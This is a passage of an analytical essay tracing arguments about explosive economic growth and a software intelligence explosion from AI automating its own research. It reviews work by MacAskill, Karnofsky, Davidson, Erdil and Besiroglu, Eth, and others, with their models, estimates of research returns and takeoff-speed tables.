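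MacAskill's colleague Andreas Mogensen raised a more basic objection in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022). MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity will survive and spread to the stars, but many people think this century matters most because humanity might not survive it. Mogensen therefore averaged over possible futures, including short ones. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, the chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least 1 in 77,000. MacAskill's figure, which assumes a trillion trillion future people, was one in a million trillion. This is a good correction, but the prior remains low for a century that decides a very long future, and MacAskill had said in a March 2020 note that this was the case he meant to discuss.

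MacAskill's other argument was that influence has grown over time. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms, knew nothing of most threats to humanity and accepted slavery, so he could have done little to improve the distant future. If knowledge keeps growing, people in later centuries should have more influence than we do. Mogensen replied that this argument implies the present is the most influential time so far, and that MacAskill's own reasoning about priors should make us doubt that.

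The two men's dispute is about influence, which MacAskill measures by how much good someone can expect to do with a given amount of money or time. The pivotal-century claim is that events this century will determine the future. MacAskill accepts that a moment can be pivotal even if nobody alive understands it well enough to act, so his argument from growing knowledge doesn't count against this claim. The low prior does count against it, and later defenders tried to overcome that prior with evidence about AI.

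### What Karnofsky kept

Karnofsky published a note on historical growth on Cold Takes in response to Garfinkel's post and the discussion under it. His best guess was that the record is "a reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth, but he was far from confident, so he also worked out which parts of his argument would hold without that pattern.

If the objections hold, Karnofsky would replace Roodman's projection with Hanson's. Both imply a dramatic acceleration this century and physical limits not long afterwards, though Hanson's could run into the next century. Karnofsky calls Hanson's forecast a reasonable best guess, but admits that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern. That assumption is the weakest part of the fallback. Garfinkel's complaint about the data also applies to Hanson's output figures, which from 10,000 BC onwards rest on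 the same population atlas that Kremer used. Hanson's forecast depends less on the data because it needs only rough averages for each era, but its timing comes from counting doublings across two or three transitions.

Karnofsky thought his answer to people who treat steady growth as normal would be only "a bit weaker" if the past consisted of separate growth modes. Davidson similarly argues that even someone who trusts no detailed model of growth knows that growth has sped up greatly, and so should give some probability to its speeding up again.

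The theory would hold up best against these objections. Karnofsky thought that doubts about ancient population figures made the case as a whole less solid but didn't change what growth models imply about AI. That was a little too quick, because Garfinkel also found that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth when one estimates a key parameter from more recent data. A feedback loop can be sound in principle and still be too weak to accelerate growth, so its strength has to be measured.

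The date now had to come almost entirely from forecasts of AI. According to Karnofsky's footnote to the note, the models typically imply that if automation merely speeds up beyond its historical pace, growth starts to accelerate before machines can do everything. On this view, the early evidence would be the pace of automation, and the ten-thousand-year record of output would mostly provide context.

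Christiano had reached a similar position in a 2020 comment on Garfinkel's post. He thought the long record justified no more than "maybe, maybe not" about a coming acceleration. That was enough for him to dismiss most arguments that this can't be the most important century because most centuries aren't. He said he was looking at what was happening in technology to judge whether this century would be the most important.

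## Attention moves from the world economy to the AI industry, 2023–2024

The mechanism that replaced world growth in the argument was already more than half a century old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one. Good, who wrote the passage in 1965, called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow. He opened the essay by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

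Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reject the word "unquestionably". If each improvement is harder to find than the last, each generation of machines may gain less than the one before, slowing progress.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out what determines which of the two outcomes occurs. They replaced the researchers in Charles Jones's research equation with machines. In the simplest case, the number of machines rises in proportion to technology and no effort is wasted, so λ is 1 and the exponent p is 2 − β. The outcome then depends only on β: growth is hyperbolic if β is below 1 and slows permanently if it is above 1. The point about bottlenecks that Davidson took up in 2021 also comes from this paper. Cunningham and colleagues treat the paper as one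 of the two foundations of the economics of the subject. The other is a 2023 report by Tom Davidson that tried to quantify the process.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson (2023), in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, asked how quickly AI would improve as it approached and passed human ability, a transition people in the field call "takeoff". He started from Cotra's forecast, which compared AI models with brains, and kept its main assumption that AI abilities rise continuously with more training compute and better algorithms.

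The model combines these into one quantity, effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that over a year a developer doubles its spending, chips deliver 30% more computation per dollar, and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.3 × 2, or 5.2.

More effective compute lets AI do more tasks. Davidson's best guess was that training a system able to do all cognitive work would take about 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2020, and that a system able to do 20% of it, weighted by economic value, would need about a ten-thousandth as much. The length of takeoff is the time effective compute takes to grow across this gap, which would be between five and six years if it grew 5.2-fold a year.

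However, the pace would increase as AI began to help raise effective compute. It would help design chips and write algorithms, and sales of the goods it produced would pay for more of both. Investors would also spend more once they saw what the systems could earn. Even partial automation would speed up research. If AI does half the tasks in a research project at negligible cost, and people move to the other half, the project goes about twice as fast, and at 90% it goes ten times as fast. The tasks that still need people limit the speed-up until all of them are automated.

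Epoch AI coded and simulated the model for Davidson and presents it in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the model takes about three years to go from 20% to 100%, and clearly superhuman systems follow within another year. Davidson put the chance of going from 20% to 100% in under three months at about 10%, in under one year at about 25%, and in under ten years at about 80%. Crossing a ten-thousandfold gap in three years requires effective compute to grow about 22-fold a year on average.

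Much of this uncertainty comes from the size of the gap, which is judged rather than measured. At the same 22-fold pace, a hundredfold gap would close in a year and a half and a millionfold gap in four and a half years. The model is more useful for showing that gradual progress can still be very fast. In it, AI systems improve without any sudden leap, yet the economy has only a few years to adjust.

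In his 2021 report, Davidson started from world output and asked whether advanced AI could raise its growth to 30% a year. His 2023 model starts from the training of AI systems, and growth in output is one of the results. The world economy still matters because it pays for the chips, but the calculation uses no figures from before the computer age. GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* records that Davidson presented the draft in March 2023 at an event hosted by Ben Garfinkel, the main critic of the ancient data. Garfinkel's criticism did not apply to the new model.

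### Whether the economy would follow

A short takeoff does not guarantee explosive growth in output. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments about whether such growth would occur if AI could do most or all of what workers do. Like Davidson, they set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year. Both worked at Epoch AI, and Davidson's employer, Open Philanthropy, funded the review, so it came from the same research community as his work.

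Erdil and Besiroglu put the most weight on increasing returns. Let d measure how much output grows when the economy expands every physical input it can buy, including AI workers. If doubling them all doubles output, d is 1. Let r be the returns to research effort, λ/β, roughly the number of times technology doubles when research effort doubles. Growth is hyperbolic when r + d is above 1. Bloom and colleagues' data give an r of about 0.32 for the American economy, so d need only exceed 0.68, and Erdil and Besiroglu think it is well above that.

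A second argument requires no new technology, only a fast-growing stock of AI workers. In the model, growth passes 30% if an AI that replaces one worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy invests. At 2023 chip prices, such an AI costs about $15,000 if the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate. The economy then needs to invest 20% of its output, which is ordinary for a rich country. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all its output. The result therefore depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's speed at 2023 prices, though chips were halving in price every two and a half years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

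They were less confident in an argument from a one-off rise in output. If AI does 90% of tasks almost for free and people concentrate on the rest, output might rise a hundredfold, assuming that goods from the two groups of tasks are only moderately good substitutes for each other. But growth would average more than 30% a year only if that rise took less than about 17.5 years.

Against these they set nine objections. They rated each in words that stand for a range of probability.

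| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | 10–33% | The gains from using it are huge, and training keeps getting cheaper |
| Land, energy or capital will run short | 10–33% | Use of land and energy could grow at least a hundredfold |
| Automation will take many decades | 10–33% | Thirty to forty years looks like the slowest case, and the last tasks add the most output |
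| AI will be too unreliable to deploy widely | 10–33% | People would have to keep about a quarter of all tasks |
| Official statistics will miss the growth | 10–33% | Past GDP estimates show little consistent bias |
| Research will prove harder than expected | 1–10% | More AI workers raise output even without new technology |
| Customers will insist on human providers | 1–10% | Output could still rise eightfold if a quarter of tasks stayed human |
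| Computers and electricity did not speed up growth | 1–10% | Neither let the economy buy more labour |
| Physics limits output | 1–10% | The economy is still very far from those limits |

The reply on regulation rests partly on the history of English export controls. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but smugglers carried both abroad. This is fair evidence that a country struggles to keep a profitable technology to itself. It is much weaker evidence about whether many governments could agree to slow one down, and large data centres are also harder to smuggle than blueprints.

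The reply about human providers is also weaker than it looks. An eightfold rise in output counts as explosive growth only if it happens within about eight years.

Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly everything, which on their scale means 33–66%. They thought any probability under 20% unreasonably low. Their introduction makes a stronger claim, giving about even odds that such AI will arrive and that explosive growth will follow. Their ratings of the nine objections alone give a wider range, a 9–57% chance that none of them holds if they are independent. They lean towards the upper end because AI good enough to overcome one bottleneck would probably overcome others, so the objections would tend to fail together. That is plausible, but it makes their estimate depend heavily on how powerful one expects advanced AI to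 be.

Erdil and Besiroglu still drew on growth history in their review. They trusted the growth model more because it explains why growth accelerated when population depended on food, why that acceleration ended in the twentieth century, and why no leading economy has sustained growth much above 3% a year. They cited the dispute between Garfinkel and Roodman, and said they would find the basic picture persuasive even if the model described the past poorly. But they also saw a reason for doubt in the past, because growth had sped up about thirtyfold since early farming before slower population growth ended the acceleration. From this one case they calculated a 40% chance that some new bottleneck would appear before growth sped up another tenfold, then lowered that estimate on other grounds.

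### The first estimates for software

The review's condition for an explosion is lenient because output feeds back through machines as well as ideas. When AI improves only AI software on a fixed stock of chips, there is no feedback through machines. Ord writes the research labour of AI systems as compute multiplied by their efficiency, so doubling efficiency doubles the workforce and nothing else. In that case r must exceed 1, rather than 1 − d as in the economy-wide version, and the 0.32 for the whole economy would fall far short. Moving the argument from the economy to the AI industry therefore removed several steps but required a higher r, so it became important to know whether software research has higher returns than research in general.

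*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) was the first systematic attempt to estimate r. The easiest method is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort, as Davidson had done in 2023, which works if both have grown steadily for a long time. Erdil and colleagues instead added random shocks to the research equation, as Roodman had done for world output, and looked for the values of λ and β that best fit the data.

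Their best case was Stockfish, an open-source chess engine with 255 measurements of its strength between 2013 and 2024. They converted playing strength into the computing time saved, and measured research effort by the number of test games that volunteers' computers completed each day. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Their estimates of λ (0.39) and β (0.48) imply that if Stockfish could do its own research, each doubling of its efficiency would take about 6% longer than the one before. An r of 1 is only a little more than one standard error away, so the data do not rule out a loop that speeds up. Simply dividing the growth rates gives an r of 2.4 for the same engine, nearly three times as high.

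The estimates of r for four other fields used only an average rate of progress over a long period and the number of people who had published on the subject. Each estimate started from a very wide range of possible values for r, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5, and was then updated on that one observation.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
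| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether a logical formula can be true) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best option under constraints) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but this is only weak support for a software-driven explosion. In three of the four fields, the range includes values well below 1. The exception, SAT solvers, has the roughest data. Its two-year doubling time comes from combining the usual rate of Moore's law with a remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The medians are also close to what simple division gives (1.44 against 1.45 for computer vision), and simple division was badly wrong for Stockfish,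 the one software case with enough data to check it. An error that large would bring every field except SAT solvers below 1. Erdil and colleagues call the results tentative and stress that one observation cannot show whether the equation fits at all.

It is also unclear what to count as research effort. If progress in computer vision came partly from more computing power for experiments, counting only authors attributes all the gains to people, and r comes out too high. The Stockfish estimate has the opposite problem because it counts tests, not people. A loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips would multiply researchers without multiplying the chips available for tests, and neither measure isolates that effect.

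Erdil and colleagues also refitted Bloom and colleagues' data on the American economy and found r of about 0.25, close to the earlier figure. But they could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). Both series rise so smoothly that 66 years of data carry about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. Even this modern, well-measured record could not show that research drove growth, just as Garfinkel had found the ancient record too poor to show whether population did.

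### Aschenbrenner's version

Few people outside economics and AI forecasting read these papers. *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the argument to a wide audience. He extrapolated trends in training compute and algorithmic efficiency, which he estimated were each growing roughly threefold a year. He also allowed for gains from turning chatbots into agents that can work on their own, and judged it plausible that AI could do the job of an AI researcher by 2027.

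Aschenbrenner then asked what the leading developers could do with such a system. He estimated that their chips could run something like 100 million copies, while a leading laboratory had a few hundred researchers working on algorithms. He argued that these copies could fit a decade of algorithmic progress, about a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, into a year or less. This could all happen inside a few companies, before AI had changed much in the rest of the economy. Aschenbrenner's system only had to automate AI research, whereas Karnofsky's PASTA had to automate science in general.

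He claimed only a tenfold speed-up from a workforce several hundred thousand times as large because he expected a shortage of chips for experiments to waste most of the extra labour. In the research equation, a λ of about 0.18 would give that speed-up. Ideas would also get harder to find as efficiency rose, but this weakens his claim less than one might expect. If research starts out ten times faster, λ and β take the Stockfish values, and the number of AI researchers grows in line with efficiency, the speed-up falls to about fourfold by the end and the decade of progress takes about 1.7 years. A loop with r below 1 can therefore still produce a very fast burst if automation arrives all at once with a huge workforce. The weak points are the tenfold start, which is a guess about how far research can go without more experiments, and the assumption that one system takes over the whole job at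 once rather than task by task as in Davidson's model.

Aschenbrenner did use growth history, but only to make the result seem less strange. He reproduced a table of Hanson's growth modes and added superintelligence, with question marks, as the next row. His estimate of the timing does not depend on that history.

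## The software feedback loop set out with numbers, 2025

Aschenbrenner's scenario of a decade of progress in a year depended on a guess about how much a vast automated workforce would speed up research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to replace such guesses with a model and data in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works. They asked whether AI progress would keep speeding up once AI did all the research, even if the number of chips stayed the same.

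### Full automation on a fixed stock of chips

Eth and Davidson define full automation as AI systems that can do every task in AI research and development, from choosing the questions and designing the experiments to writing the code and testing the results. They then hold the stock of chips constant, which they consider cautious because companies would keep buying chips. This also lets them ask whether better software is enough by itself, in which case the years needed to design chips and build factories wouldn't limit the pace.

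Software here means everything that improves AI other than more or better chips, including neural network design, training methods, data, and programs that let a model use tools or work in steps. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold. The training efficiency of large language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an estimated range of five to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but part of that came from cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of about six months for efficiency in both training and running models. That estimate leaves out most of the gains from refining a model after training, as well as abilities that earlier models lacked.

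There would also be many automated researchers, because training a model takes far more computation than running it. A company that has finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading model could run in 2025, each producing about ten words a second, and expected the number to reach many millions within a few years.

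Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) made a similar estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, based on how much text AI systems produce when they do research. Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper, so it builds on their earlier work and is not an independent check. The chips that OpenAI uses to run its models can generate about 10^13 tokens (word fragments) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives a workforce equivalent to about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers.

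This estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts will need no more computing to run than today's, and that OpenAI would use all this capacity for research instead of for its customers. The first assumption is more doubtful. Eth and Davidson note that the earliest systems able to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds of computing to do as much useful work as a person does in one. If they needed a thousand, the 20 million researchers would shrink to 20,000, which is not far above the number of people they would replace.

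### When the loop speeds up

A large workforce makes research faster at the moment of automation, but the pace could then rise or fall. Eth and Davidson explain what determines the direction with a toy example in which AI researchers write papers. Enough papers let them double the efficiency of the AI systems, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers. At the start, one researcher writes one paper a month. The first doubling requires two papers, so it takes two months.

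Suppose that each doubling of the number of researchers takes three times as many papers as the last. Two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, four researchers need four and a half months to write the next 18, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers, two researchers write the next three in a month and a half, every later doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up in the second because the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed.

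Jones's research equation, dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β), gives the same result in general form, with A now standing for the quality of AI software (λ again reflects wasted effort, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find). While people do the research, the research effort E rises only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, E is the work of AI systems on a fixed stock of chips. If software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research, then E = kA for some constant k, and

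dA/dt = (kA)^λ × A^(1−β) = cA^(1+λ−β)

where c is k^λ. The growth rate of A is therefore cA^(λ−β), which rises as A rises only if λ is larger than β. Since r is λ/β, this is the condition that r is above 1.

Under the equation, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Since β = λ/r, this factor equals 2^(λ(1/r−1)), so r determines whether the doublings get shorter or longer, and λ affects by how much. Two estimates with the same r but different values of λ can therefore imply very different speeds.

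Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research done to date doubles. This equals λ/β when λ is 1, because A^β is then proportional to accumulated research, so doubling the research doubles A 1/β times. Their illustrations assume λ is 1. If the first doubling after automation takes one month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3 instead, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. They note that accounting for wasted effort (a λ below 1) would bring both paths closer to steady exponential growth.

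Eth and Davidson reserve the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps accelerating on fixed hardware, while Chan and colleagues use it for the compression of years of progress into months or less. Progress can meet one definition without meeting the other. With r at 0.7, for example, Eth and Davidson call a 30-fold gain within a year a fizzle, though it is a lot of progress by ordinary standards.

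### Whether better AI amounts to more researchers

The rest of the argument follows from E = kA by algebra, so the conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. It is sound for one kind of improvement, a reduction in the computation needed to run an AI researcher. If a new method halves that computation, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and research effort doubles.

Most measurements of software progress, including the ones behind the estimates of r, concern the computation needed to train a system. A developer who can train more efficiently usually trains a more capable system rather than simply running more copies of the old one. To reach E = kA, Chan and colleagues assume that greater capability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". It could be wrong in either direction. They suggest that a huge number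 of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius, in which case gains in capability are worth more than the equation allows.

Eth and Davidson avoid the problem by defining a doubling of software as any improvement that raises AI systems' contribution to research as much as doubling their number would. This makes E = kA true, but nobody has measured r in those units.

By a rough calculation, if research effort grows as A^c instead of as A, the condition for acceleration becomes cr > 1. Eth and Davidson describe a case in which c would be one half. If every improvement let developers reach the same performance with a smaller model, a model half the size would cost half as much to run and a quarter as much to train, since it would also need half as much training data. Training efficiency would then rise twice as fast as running efficiency, and r would have to be above 2. They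 doubt that this is typical, because some methods cut only the cost of running a model. In the one direct comparison they cite, for image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. This suggests that c is close to 1, but the evidence comes from a single field that ended up with much smaller models than those now doing research.

### Estimates of the returns

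The same r should describe research by people and research by machines, so economists can try to estimate it before full automation. Eth and Davidson started from Erdil and colleagues' 2024 estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, and gave less weight to the paper's other fields because they have less in common with current AI. They also made a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms improved by about 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, which they advise readers to take with "an especially large grain of salt".

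They then adjusted for what these figures leave out. Training methods, refinements after training and ways of running models faster multiply one another, which might double r, and new capabilities might double it again. Their best guess became 1 to 4. But the past gains came while computing power was growing fast, and some of the progress that seems due to researchers may have come from larger experiments. Allowing for a fixed stock of chips, they cut the range to about 0.5 to 2. The geometric midpoint of that range is 1, so their evidence leaves the loop about as likely to speed up as to slow down. The upward adjustments are also judgements about the size of unmeasured effects, and without them the range would be mostly below 1.

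Eth and Davidson had heard that unpublished work at Epoch AI found returns for language models at least as high as for computer vision. That November, Ho and Whitfill (2025) published estimates for language models, and new ones for two other fields, in an Epoch AI newsletter titled *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field and compared it with the average rate of software improvement.

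| Field | 90% range for r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.38–2.71 |
| Language models | 1.07–3.21 |

The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and the highest is for language models. Only the range for language models is entirely above 1. The ranges for the other two fields are somewhat lower than those in the 2024 paper, which Ho co-wrote.

Ho and Whitfill do not put much trust in these numbers. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from elsewhere, such as a technique for training deep networks that came largely from computer vision. They had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume steady progress, although models trained to reason step by step may have sped it up. Jones also wrote the equation for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, while here it is applied to a workforce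 that grows by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation would allow an infinite number of researchers to make infinite progress in five minutes, though in reality they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

The other method avoids counting papers. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. If compute accounts for two-thirds of the combined input to research and staff for one-third, r is about 0.96. This method has a similar flaw to counting papers from one field, because it leaves out ideas from academic research. Researchers and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so including universities would lower the growth of inputs and raise r.

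Compute matters even more for what happens after automation. If two-thirds of the input is compute and its supply stops growing, extra AI researchers increase only the remaining third, so Ho and Whitfill divide their estimates by three, which puts all of them below 1. They conclude that better statistics on old data will not settle the question, and propose experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover.

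### The worked example and what happens when its numbers change

Chan and colleagues use these estimates, without the division by three, to show how quickly full automation could speed up AI progress. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which gives an r of about 1.39. They start the loop at the pace given by recent estimates, with software improvements doubling training efficiency every 4.5 months. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Successive doublings take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months, and so on.

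Each doubling of software raises the growth rate by 31%, so the rate becomes ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, which take about 17 months. By then software is 512 times as good as at the start, compared with about 14 times if the pace had stayed the same. A year of progress at the initial pace would then take about five weeks. If the same series continued, it would reach infinity less than two months later, so the equation must stop working soon after the tenfold speedup the example is meant to illustrate.

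The λ of 1.40 is oddly high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Duplicated work should keep λ at 1 or below. Bigger teams can gain from specialising, but a gain this large is hard to believe. The figure is probably so high because the data give little information about λ and β separately, a problem that Erdil and colleagues had already met with American productivity data. λ affects the speed, so the example changes a good deal when r stays at 1.39 and λ takes more ordinary values.

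| λ | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 (Chan and colleagues) | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 (no wasted effort) | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.39 (the estimate for the chess engine Stockfish) | 1.39 | 93% | 56 months |
| 1.40 | 0.73 | 143% | Never |

In the third row, reaching tenfold speed takes 31 doublings, which would make software about two billion times as good as at the start. Software may reach its limits before then.

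The last row uses the bottom of the range for computer vision. The first four doublings take 4.5, 6.4, 9.2 and 13.2 months, and all nine take about 21 years instead of 17 months. After 17 months, software has improved between six- and sevenfold, less than half as much as it would have at a constant pace, and progress has slowed to under 40% of its original speed. The two paths would be hard to tell apart at the start, since the first doubling takes 4.5 months in both and the second takes 6.4 months in this one and 3.4 in the other.

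The example starts at today's pace, although full automation would presumably make research much faster from the start by adding millions of AI researchers. If research started eight times faster, the loop with an r of 0.73 would still produce more than six doublings in its first year, compared with fewer than three at today's pace. The loop's effect therefore depends on the size of the initial jump in speed as well as on r.

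### How fast and how far

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, August 2025) added the jump to the calculation, along with a limit on how good software can get. The paper starts with an AI system that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It then holds compute constant and simulates what follows.

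The model has three main inputs. It draws a value for each at random, many times over, from a chosen range in which equal ratios are treated as equally likely.

| Input | Range | Middle value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2–32 times | 8 times | Surveys of AI researchers, a list of gains that automated researchers could make, and a simple growth model |
| Returns to research effort (r), with compute fixed | 0.4–3.6 | 1.2 | Past growth in research effort and software efficiency, with adjustments for compute and for AI getting smarter |
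| Distance to the limits of software | A million- to a 10^16-fold improvement | About 10^10-fold | A comparison with human learning, plus guesswork |

Davidson and Houlden account for compute by splitting research input into labour and experiments. If labour has a weight of α and experiments a weight of 1 − α, extra AI researchers increase only the labour input, and r becomes αλ/β. Ho and Whitfill later applied the same kind of reduction, but Davidson and Houlden offset it with upward adjustments for AI systems becoming smarter. Their range for r gives about a 60% chance that progress speeds up after the initial jump.

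The basic equation shows growth exploding but not where it stops, so Davidson and Houlden set a limit on how far software can improve. They suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations. The human brain performs roughly 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, so software could improve about 10,000-fold before it learned as efficiently as a person. They add further gains for better data and better learning methods than people have, and admit that this part is mostly guesswork. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software until it reaches zero at the limit.

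They compare the results with the recent pace of AI progress from all sources, attributing half of that progress to software and half to compute. Three years of progress at that overall pace is a thousandfold gain in effective compute, which software alone would take six years to deliver at its recent pace. Their probabilities, rounded to one significant figure, are as follows.

| Amount of progress | Within a year | Within four months |
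|---|---|---|
| At least three years | 60% | 40% |
| At least ten years | 20% | 10% |

For comparison, ChatGPT came out three years after GPT-2, and OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 three years after that, in 2025. Davidson and Houlden also use an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe what six years of progress might mean. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would end with 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Each would be ahead of the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and the median one.

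The chance of three years of progress in one depends more on the initial speed-up than on the feedback loop. Software progress running six times as fast for a year would be enough, and the range for the speed-up gives about a 60% chance of at least that, the same as the headline figure. The two figures cover somewhat different cases, because a low r can slow down a fast start and a high r can make up for a slow one. The middle values also suggest that the initial speed-up matters more. An eightfold speed-up from 900 times as much labour (30 copies at 30 times the speed) implies that αλ is about 0.3. With r at 1.2, each doubling then takes about 97% as long as the last. Because r falls as software nears its limit, it drops below 1 after only a sixth of the possible doublings. In this middle case, three years of progress take about eight months, compared with nine if the loop added no further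 acceleration.

Achieving ten years of progress in one year depends much more on the loop. Davidson and Houlden think it requires returns to stay favourable almost until software reaches its limit, and that limit to be more than 10^10-fold away. They consider this plausible but unlikely. They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a new way of building AI that gets far more out of the same effective compute. These broad conclusions hold in two variations of the model, one in which companies retrain each system from scratch and one in which automation arrives gradually.

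The result falls between earlier views. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom found it plausible that AI could go from human level to far beyond it in days or weeks. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group of forecasters, AI systems make about six years of progress in eight months, by Davidson and Houlden's estimate. The two tentatively give a 20% chance that the real loop would be faster than that. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, by contrast, doubted that a software loop could produce more than a tenfold improvement before something stopped it.

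Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. The ranges for all three inputs rest partly on judgement, and the one for the limits of software is the least certain. The model assumes that progress follows smooth trends, so it could miss a sudden new method or a dead end shortly after automation, and it doesn't represent how AI systems would make their discoveries. It also holds compute constant, which makes the estimates too low if companies keep buying chips. But it assumes that after full automation nobody pauses to understand a new system, check that it is safe or get legal advice, which makes the estimates too high for a company that doesn't run the loop as fast as it can.

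## The pivotal-century claim rebuilt on automated research, 2025–2026

Davidson and Houlden's simulation covers only improvements in AI software. The pivotal-century claim also requires an explanation of how better software would change the rest of the world and why those changes would last. William MacAskill, who had argued in 2019 that this century was very unlikely to be the most influential one, addressed both questions with Fin Moorhouse in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, March 2025).

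### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the growth of human research effort, about 4% a year, with the growth of AI research effort, measured as the number of human researchers needed to match what all AI systems contribute. The price of running a model of a given quality falls about tenfold a year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens when OpenAI released it in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. If developers used all of these gains to run more copies, the number of AI researchers would grow 25-fold a year. Cheaper chips contribute to both trends, so this figure probably counts some gains twice.

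The paper describes AI effort as growing more than 500 times faster than human effort, based on annual growth rates of roughly 2,400% and 4%. Jones's research equation depends instead on how often each quantity doubles, and by that measure AI effort grows about 80 times as fast. That gap is still huge, and it is enough to support the paper's conclusion.

Fast growth in AI research effort makes little difference while AI does only a small part of the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI effort to match human effort within two decades, and perhaps well within one. If AI systems did the work of 100,000 expert researchers and that number grew 25-fold a year, they would overtake the world's roughly ten million human researchers in about 17 months and match all 8 billion people in three and a half years.

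The conservative scenario is slower. Training runs stop growing, there is no software feedback loop, algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year and computing power for running models doubles each year. AI effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. (One passage says ten-billion-fold, but the inputs support only the smaller figure.)

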